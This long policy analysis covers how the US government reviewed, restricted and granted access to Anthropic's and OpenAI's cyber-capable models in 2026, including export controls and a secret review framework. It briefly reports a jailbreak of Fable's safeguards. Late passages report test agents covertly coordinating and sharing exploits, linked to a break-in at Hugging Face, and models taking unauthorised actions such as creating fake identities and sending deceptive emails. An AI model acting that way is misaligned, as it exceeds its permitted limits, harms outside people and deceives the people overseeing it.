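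The companies disagreed most about whether safeguards worked. OpenAI wrote in April that its safeguards were good enough to release its current models broadly, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for more powerful models. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. Each company's view suited its own release plans. An outside tester could help settle the question by measuring how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards and how much harmful help a model then gives.

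By October the two designs had become more similar. Anthropic opened a programme that security teams could apply to, with three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of those levels.

### Promote, manage or deny by default

A year earlier, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had offered developers a method for making such choices. Its paper *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes "differential access", which means shaping who gets a model so that defenders gain more than attackers. The method has three main approaches, which become stricter as models become more dangerous.

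| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The model's abilities are modest, or open models already match them | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | The risk is medium or fairly high | Different groups at different levels, with safeguards for the general public | Checks are complicated and can delay legitimate defenders |
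| Deny by default | The model could give a criminal group the hacking skills of a state | A few vetted defenders or, at the extreme, only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without while powerful attackers may build or steal something similar |

A developer first measures the model's skill. IAPS suggests using a scale from AISI that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's highest score in any area becomes its overall score, so a model that writes exploits as well as a state's hackers rates near the top even if its other skills are at an apprentice's level. The developer then considers how important each defender is to others and how securely the defender would handle the model.

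Trusted Access for Cyber, with its three levels of access to GPT-5.5, is a clear case of managed access. IAPS's own example also has three levels.

Glasswing is harder to classify. Only about 50 organisations could use Mythos, and everyone else was limited to Anthropic's weaker models, which looks like deny by default. But IAPS also describes a scheme in which a developer brings together a small, trusted group of companies whose software many others depend on. IAPS classes this as managed access, and it is almost exactly what Anthropic did. Because the approaches overlap, Glasswing probably belongs between the two, closer to deny by default. The credits and donations add an element of promotion.

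Under the IAPS method, each developer assesses its own model and sets its own goals, so the method could not have made the two companies agree. IAPS noted in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use with safeguards, scored close to Mythos on cybersecurity tests within weeks of the Mythos announcement. An equities review board would have had to justify treating two models with similar abilities so differently.

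### The contractor incident

Glasswing had a security failure almost immediately. On 21 April, Bloomberg News reported that a handful of people in a private online chat group had been using Mythos without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. One member's job at an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

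Anthropic said it was investigating the report. It had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised. He pointed out that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that every addition to the list made a leak more likely. He also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. No public evidence supports this guess, but a foreign intelligence service would have had the motive and far greater resources than the chat group.

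The incident resembles the theft of the NSA's EternalBlue exploit, since in both cases the owner lost control of something it was trying to restrict. But the NSA could not recall EternalBlue once the Shadow Brokers had posted it. The chat group reportedly used Mythos through a contractor's systems, and no report suggests that it copied the model, so Anthropic could still shut the group out. If someone had stolen the model's parameters, Anthropic could not have recalled them either.

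### Who was left out

The partner list also caused disputes. Just Security wrote that the White House was reportedly fighting Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations. Anthropic still added about 150 on 2 June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of close collaboration beforehand with groups that included the US government. The public does not know whether the White House dropped its objection, obtained changes or lost the argument.

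The government's motives are also unclear. Officials may have feared more leaks, since each new partner gives more people access. They may also have wanted to preserve an advantage for American agencies, which can't use a flaw for spying once defenders fix it. Under the VEP, an agency with such a concern would have to state it to other agencies, some of which might disagree. No such forum existed for Mythos in the spring of 2026. The government created a formal process for reviewing models only in June, through Executive Order 14409.

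Allied governments had little access either. Just Security reported that European allies felt sidelined and asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. The VEP's charter would have required the board to consider relations with other countries, although it gave those countries no seat on it.

IAPS found that US federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes than technology firms. The two companies also had a limited view of the threats because they lacked the government's classified intelligence. Glasswing concentrated on commercial and open-source software, so it did not cover programs that agencies had written for themselves, which only the government can repair.

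Adding a hospital or water company to the list might not help it much. IAPS estimated that Mythos cost about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A hospital that runs around the clock also can't keep shutting down its systems to install patches. It might gain more from a cheaper model that helped its staff work out which ten flaws to fix first and how to protect the machines they could not patch. IAPS therefore wanted the government to negotiate access for such organisations and pay for tools they could use.

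According to Just Security, organisations that cannot defend themselves may also move their systems to large cloud companies that have the strongest models. That could make a small hospital safer, but it would give control of more of the world's computers to a few firms, several of which were on Anthropic's first list.

### How the government used Mythos

Before it had access to Mythos, the government was divided about Anthropic. In March 2026 the Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Just Security reported that several agencies, including the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, were working around the ban to test Mythos for defence. In June, agency technology chiefs still lacked clear White House directions on how to get and use the model, according to *Lack of White House guidance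 has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

The NSA seems to have had a closer relationship with Anthropic than a customer would. According to the June report, Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt Mythos. The report is also the main public evidence of offensive work, but its unnamed sources described what the NSA could do to foreign networks and did not report an actual attack.

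More is known about a test on the government's own computers, although the two public accounts differ. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the test together through Project Glasswing. Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, the official said, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The official did not repeat Warner's claim about almost all classified systems. The NSA and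 Anthropic declined to comment.

The official's account does not confirm Warner's, because finding a flaw is different from exploiting it. Both accounts could be true if Mythos found the flaws within hours and someone, or the model itself, exploited them later. Warner may also have compressed a longer explanation into one sentence. The official's version is safer to rely on because it is more specific about what the model did, but it also comes from a single person whom the public cannot question.

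Neither account covers what happened to the flaws afterwards. Classified networks run a lot of ordinary commercial software. If Mythos found a new flaw in a program that hospitals also use, the VEP's charter would normally require the agency to submit the flaw for review.

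## The June 2026 review order and the shutdown of Anthropic's models

In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order under which developers could volunteer cyber-capable models for government inspection up to 90 days before giving them to trusted partners. President Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington.

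Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning and passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review would become a licensing regime and help China catch up. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the opponents and OpenAI as a supporter.

Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. The final text is almost identical to the leaked draft printed in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, except that the review window shrank from 90 days to 30. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that developers recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model qualified and used the full window, the government would be reviewing about six models at a time with a 90-day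 window and about two with a 30-day window.

### What section 3 of the order sets up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House's Executive Order 14409, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to jointly design the review. They were to consult NIST, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.

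The review starts with a classified benchmark that measures a model's cyber abilities. A model that scores above a threshold is a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its own model scored.

The NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials. The wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, describes the NSA as a gatekeeper and calls it significant that the role went to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. NIST, which houses CAISI, is not among the bodies the director must consult about the determination.

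A developer that chooses to take part would go through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", under agreed terms on confidentiality, security and use.
3. It works with the government to select those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The order sets no length for the partner stage and no test that a model must pass before public release.

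Section 3 ends with a clause saying that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The White House repeated the point in a post quoted by Fortune (2026): "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". But the clause applies only to section 3 and does not limit the government's other powers, including export controls, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

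### The clearinghouse and the companion memorandum

To handle the flaws that such models find, the order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteer to join. The clearinghouse would coordinate who scans which software, check that reported flaws are real, and help decide which to fix first and how to distribute the patches.

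Suppose three companies use different models to scan the hospitals' login program, and all three find the missing length check. Without coordination, the program's maker gets three reports and has to work out that they describe the same flaw. A clearinghouse could assign the scan to one company, confirm the flaw once and tell the maker how urgent it is. That would help with the backlog that open-source maintainers faced under Project Glasswing.

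It was unclear who would pay for the clearinghouse. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report also warned that a government store of cyber-threat data and model details could attract attackers. Ropes & Gray advised companies to consider whether a court could later demand the information they had shared.

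The order doesn't mention the VEP, although the NSA helps form the clearinghouse. A company that reports the length check presumably expects the government to help fix it. The order doesn't forbid an intelligence agency from exploiting the flaw in the meantime, or require agencies to hand over flaws they have found themselves.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Agencies had 120 days, until early October, to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in new models from several suppliers.

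Under NSPM-11, agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system their missions depend on, or substantially change it without government approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are allowed. A developer that supplies a model to the NSA on these terms would give up much of its power to withdraw access later.

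The NSA therefore has an interest in the models it judges. Under the order, its director decides what counts as a covered model, and under the memorandum the agency is supposed to get the best models as soon as possible. A delay for everybody else does the NSA little harm if it already has a copy, and may even keep others from finding the flaws it is using. No public evidence shows that this interest has influenced a designation, but the order contains no safeguard against that.

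### The order beside the VEP charter

The order and the 2017 charter involve many of the same agencies but give them very different powers.

| | VEP charter | Section 3 of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board of ten departments and agencies | The NSA's director on what is covered; the government and the developer together on partners |
| Intelligence and military stakes | Seats for Defense, the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence | The NSA decides; other Defense officials may advise |
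| Civilian cyber defence | Seat for Homeland Security | CISA advises on what is covered and helps design the framework |
| Banks | Seat for the Treasury | The Treasury helps design the framework |
| Industry and trade | Seat for Commerce | NIST advises on the framework |
| Police work, foreign relations and power systems | Seats for Justice, State and Energy | No named role |
| Role of the owner | None for the software's maker | The developer takes part if it wishes and helps choose partners |
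| Vote | Yes, if members cannot agree | None |
| Right to contest | Any agency with a stake can contest a preliminary decision | None stated |
| Published criteria | Yes | None; the benchmark is classified |
| Default | Disclose the flaw | None |
| Later review | At least yearly for flaws kept secret | None required |

The order allows coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate", so the State Department or the Energy Department could join the design work. But they would have no right to take part, and nobody would have to explain leaving them out.

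Suppose CISA wanted 300 water companies to get a new model at once, and the NSA wanted to limit it to 20 partners. Under the charter's rules, Homeland Security could force a vote and contest the result, but under the order CISA could only try to persuade the NSA or take the dispute to the White House informally. The water companies would have no say in either system, though CISA has separate instructions under the order to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

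The order's review is also narrower. The VEP board weighs the value of a secret flaw against the danger to people who use the software, whereas a benchmark measures only how capable a model is. Officials could weigh defenders' needs when they and the developer pick partners, but the order gives them no criteria for doing so. Section 3 is therefore closer to a secret test followed by a negotiation than to an equities review.

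Under the voluntary process, an AI developer can refuse to hand over its model, whereas a software maker can't stop the government from keeping a flaw secret under the VEP. But the government soon showed that it had considerable power over developers outside the voluntary process.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also gave a small number of Glasswing partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

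This account of the main events is based on Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), and Anthropic's statements. Times are Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have found a way round Fable's safeguards |
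| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by an Anthropic source's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has switched both models off for everyone |
| 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff have arrived in Washington; security experts publish a letter of protest |
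| 16 June | Talks have stalled |
| 26 June | Commerce allows listed organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Jassy had raised the matter on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else, and they suggested telling Bessent. Jassy also said the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models were a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want Anthropic's models off the market.

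Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere, with civil and criminal penalties for disobeying. News Times (2026), in a Bloomberg report on the letter, noted that Lutnick had not explained why the restrictions were necessary.

The rule applied inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a hospital in Ohio employed a Canadian security engineer on a work visa, Anthropic could not let the engineer use Fable. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic cut off all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

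That explanation is plausible for a consumer product with a huge number of users. It is less complete for Mythos 5, which had few users, all known organisations, although they employ foreign nationals too. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, noted in passing that shutting down access may also serve a political purpose.

### The legal basis

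Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

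Mayer Brown, another law firm, identified three unusual steps in how the Commerce Department applied these powers to Fable and Mythos. The department treated a model itself as controlled technology, when an earlier rule had covered only model weights, the parameters needed to copy it. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Finally, it applied a rule about certain countries' intelligence services to every foreign person.

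Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. The legal doubts did not keep the models running in June, as Anthropic complied within five hours, but how far a president can go without a new statute matters for any future review.

### What the government was worried about

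The main reason that officials and people close to them gave for the controls was the "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that Amazon had found in Fable. Fortune (2026) reported Sacks as saying that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico, in a remark quoted by IAPP, that the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

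An administration official said the talks had begun early that day, but a source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. In both accounts, the discussion lasted less than a day.

Another reason was distrust over who was using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 further organisations for access, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one addition, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

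Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited an unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when the two discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

The jailbreak got round Fable's safeguards, but it does not fully explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to chosen partners. Worries about the partner list would explain that part of the order better. An administration official told Axios that anything at Mythos's level or above had to go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its own defences. This third explanation would cover both models, and it sounds a lot like the preclearance that section 3 had disclaimed ten days earlier.

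### The security experts' objection

On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published a letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories that evening, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Two days later, *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, put the number above 100.

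The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. They wrote that the ability that alarmed the White House was also available from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Stamos said that what Fable had produced also helps defenders understand a flaw, and that only the Mythos versions could turn such work into a complete automated attack.

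Katie Moussouris, who signed the letter, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions an ordinary defender would ask. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could reproduce the single exploit demonstration in the report.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and many of the signatories wanted to use Fable at work. But anyone with access to the older models and the report could repeat the test, and the government never published evidence against the result. The public evidence on this jailbreak favours the experts.

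The narrow jailbreak is weaker evidence about Fable's safeguards in general, though if a mild trick gets past them, a better one might release more of what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that someone would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one in Fable without finding it. The company relied on making jailbreaks narrow or expensive and on monitoring users to catch the rest. A review could fairly examine whether that is good enough for a model at Mythos's level, but one narrow jailbreak can't settle the question.

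### How access returned

Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter of 26 June, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable, which had much heavier safeguards, stayed off. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government trusted its own list of users more than Anthropic's safeguards.

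Four days later, Lutnick ended the requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why a worldwide shutdown was justified.

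Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Outsiders can't tell how much the classifier mattered compared with Anthropic's other concessions. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, share serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for government research, and join the new clearinghouse.

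Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would rate how much more an attacker could do with a jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on the first measure. A scale like this could have given officials and the company specific criteria to argue about on 12 June.

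### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

The government turned to OpenAI next. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science policy office had asked the company to restrict its coming GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch.

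The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration would approve customers case by case, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* said the criteria were unclear.

The limits covered all three versions, although OpenAI described the middle one, Terra, as roughly matching GPT-5.5, which the public could already use. Terra might still have been better at hacking than its general scores suggested. But reviewers looking at each version separately would have had to explain why customers should wait for Terra.

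Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said its participation was voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. Techopedia relayed a report that Lutnick had called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn against a public release without approval. If that report is accurate, OpenAI's participation was voluntary only in a narrow sense, because Altman had just watched Lutnick shut down a competitor's models. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the default.

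The public release followed on 9 July, after further testing. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, wrote that the White House had cleared it, while Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* said the Commerce Department had. Both articles relied on Axios. The confusion is understandable, since no published rule assigned the decision to either the White House or the department.

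### Deciding without a settled procedure

Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned Lutnick about the procedure on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, when it first warned Anthropic, whether the company had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return. One of the four, Ted Lieu, was a sponsor of the PATCH Act. An equities review with published rules would have answered several of these questions in advance.

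The lack of rules also affected whose views the government heard. Amazon's chief executive could reach the Treasury Secretary on the day he raised the problem. The security experts had to publish an open letter after the decision, and the hospitals and utilities that might have used the models had no obvious way to give their views. CAISI had relevant expertise, but no public account shows that it assessed Amazon's findings before Lutnick sent his letter.

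OpenAI's case went more smoothly. Officials acted before the launch, so no customer lost a model it already depended on, and the wait lasted about two weeks. But the government used a different instrument for each company and published no standard that would have let either predict the result.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, worry that decisions like these will discourage companies from reporting problems. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model might not tell the government if doing so could bring a sudden ban. The June cases don't show this happening, and Anthropic promised to share more. But it made that promise while trying to get its models back, so the promise is weak evidence of what developers will do when they have a choice.

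Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would overreach in an emergency. The best argument for the way the government acted is that agencies had until August to finish the order's framework, and officials who believed Fable was dangerous could not wait that long. But a formal process can also be fast. The VEP sets a one-day deadline for flaws that others are already exploiting. On that timetable, a warning received on Thursday 11 June would have produced a decision by the end of Friday, the day Lutnick sent the letter. One day is too short to test a claim like Amazon's properly, so a model review that fast would have to treat its first decision as temporary and set a date for checking the evidence.

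## The unpublished review framework and the bills in Congress, August to December 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to design a voluntary review for AI models with strong cyber abilities. On Monday 3 August, the White House announced that the agencies had met the deadline, but it did not release the framework, say who had seen it, or give a date for the first reviews. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On Tuesday 4 August, officials went through the final version with those three, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies.

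Nearly everything the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who learned of them through the White House meetings and spoke to reporters anonymously. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* has the fullest account. For *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) spoke to one person familiar with the briefing but took some details from earlier reports, so the two articles only partly confirm each other.

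| Provision | Basis | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The government gets a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners do | Published order | When the first review began |
| A classified benchmark measures cyber abilities | Published order | The threshold |
| Covered models are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk | Unnamed sources | What the last two terms mean |
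| The framework excludes open models | Unnamed sources | Whether a developer may volunteer one anyway |
| Reviewers keep models in high-security environments and log all access | Unnamed sources | Who reads the logs |
| Various officials take part, rather than a single office | Unnamed sources | Which officials, and who settles a disagreement |
| Developers should submit versions close to release | Unnamed sources | How close |

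### What the reported terms would mean in practice

The order tied coverage to a cyber benchmark. The reported definition is vaguer, so a developer has to guess what officials consider state of the art or a risk to national security. The developer can ask the government about a particular model, but can't rely on the answer when planning a year ahead. The VEP's entry test is much easier to apply, since a flaw only has to be newly discovered and not publicly known.

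The exclusion of open models leaves a large gap. According to Axios' sources, the framework explicitly avoids restricting open models that developers have already released. The government gives up little by this, because nobody can recall such a model. But because an open model can't be recalled, a month of testing before release would be more valuable for it than for a closed one.

A practical argument for excluding open models is that reviewing them would mostly burden American developers. Nolan points out that the open models that worry Washington most come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A Chinese company is unlikely to volunteer its next model to the NSA. Some American developers of open models still dislike the exclusion, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others expect it to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because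 those companies would face fewer obstacles.

Asking for versions close to release lets reviewers test roughly what customers will get, including the safeguards, but they miss what happens while the developer is still using the model internally. Nolan relays an example that OpenAI's security researchers gave at a conference in August. In early May, AI agents working on tests of an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time they used it to share partial exploits and divide up work. The researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, back to this behaviour, and a review just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

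One reported rule might cover that gap. Axios wrote that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, who would have to stop or reduce their use of the model for up to a month. The wording could also refer to government employees, in which case the rule would protect the model from leaks and make it harder for an agency to use it in operations while supposedly testing it. Access logs would help prevent such use only if someone outside the testing agency checks them.

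Testing can endanger outsiders, which is another reason for strict handling. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in July two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Among other things, the models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. Any American agency that tests models this way will need to contain them.

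Involving "various administration officials" makes the review a little more like the VEP. But under the order, the NSA's director still decides which models count as covered, and neither Axios nor Nolan describes fixed seats, votes or a way for an outvoted agency to contest a result.

### Who gets on the trusted partner list

By August the government had some experience choosing trusted partners. In June it had reportedly approved 111 more organisations for Mythos and then cleared OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6.

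It has not published criteria for choosing partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Early access is valuable commercially as well as for security. If one of two competing banks can scan its payment server with a new model six weeks before the other, it can fix its flaws sooner and advertise that it has.

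Secret criteria could also hide favouritism. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes a hypothetical case in which officials give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. The Center presents no evidence that this has happened, but argues that the present rules would allow it to happen without outsiders finding out.

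Allied governments do not know whether they can be partners. Axios' sources could not say in August whether they can, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the question of whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments as unresolved. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

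*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, came out in June, after the order but before the framework. It argued that the shutdown of Fable and Mythos had shown allies that they could lose access to a model overnight, and that this would push them to build their own or rely on open ones, including Chinese models. A group of British companies that includes BAE Systems had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model.

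RUSI accepted that governments may have good reasons to inspect models and that staged access can be sensible. It objected mainly to criteria that outsiders cannot see. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to a model, but under powers set out in a published law.

The harm to allies depends on which software they use. If an American partner finds the missing length check in the hospitals' login program and the maker issues a patch, British hospitals that run the program can install it too. But American partners have little reason to scan a records system that only British hospitals use, so the hospitals gain nothing for that system. Adding a British agency to the list would help protect such systems, though it would also increase the risk of a leak.

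### The argument over secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked why the White House was withholding an unclassified document, an official said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official gave no example of harm from publication.

Opposition to the framework came from several political directions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for enforceable AI rules, called it the rulebook for protecting the public and wrote, in a post quoted by Nolan, that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, expected a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything the Biden administration had imposed.

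In early September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the review framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner wrote the same on 13 October.

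The complaint about large firms is strong even if officials treat every applicant fairly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the draft, so they could object to terms that did not suit them. A smaller developer that reaches the same ability next year will have to learn the rules from the government after its competitors have helped shape them.

The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret do not justify hiding the procedure. The White House published the VEP's steps, deadlines, members and criteria in 2017 while keeping individual flaws secret, and it could publish the same facts about model reviews.

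Critics also want to see test results. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". That is an overstatement, because Britain's AI Security Institute had published detailed results for Mythos in the spring. But those results support the groups' broader demand for public testing, since the institute reported the model's level of skill without giving attackers instructions.

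Whether the arrangement amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The framework is formally voluntary, but the Center for American Progress argues that the June export controls on Anthropic's models were an implicit threat to every other developer. The controls are good evidence that refusing would have been risky in the summer, but they don't show how officials would treat a refusal under the finished framework. For a developer, the arrangement could be worse than licensing, because a licence applicant normally knows the conditions and can challenge a denial.

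The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to give presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose each use of that power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it.

### The NSA's ambitions and a proposal for outside checks

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The official did not name the companies taking part in the voluntary programme. "All" is broader than the reported framework, which leaves out open models and probably many less advanced closed ones. The NSA can download open models like anyone else, so the remark matters most for the closed models that the framework leaves out.

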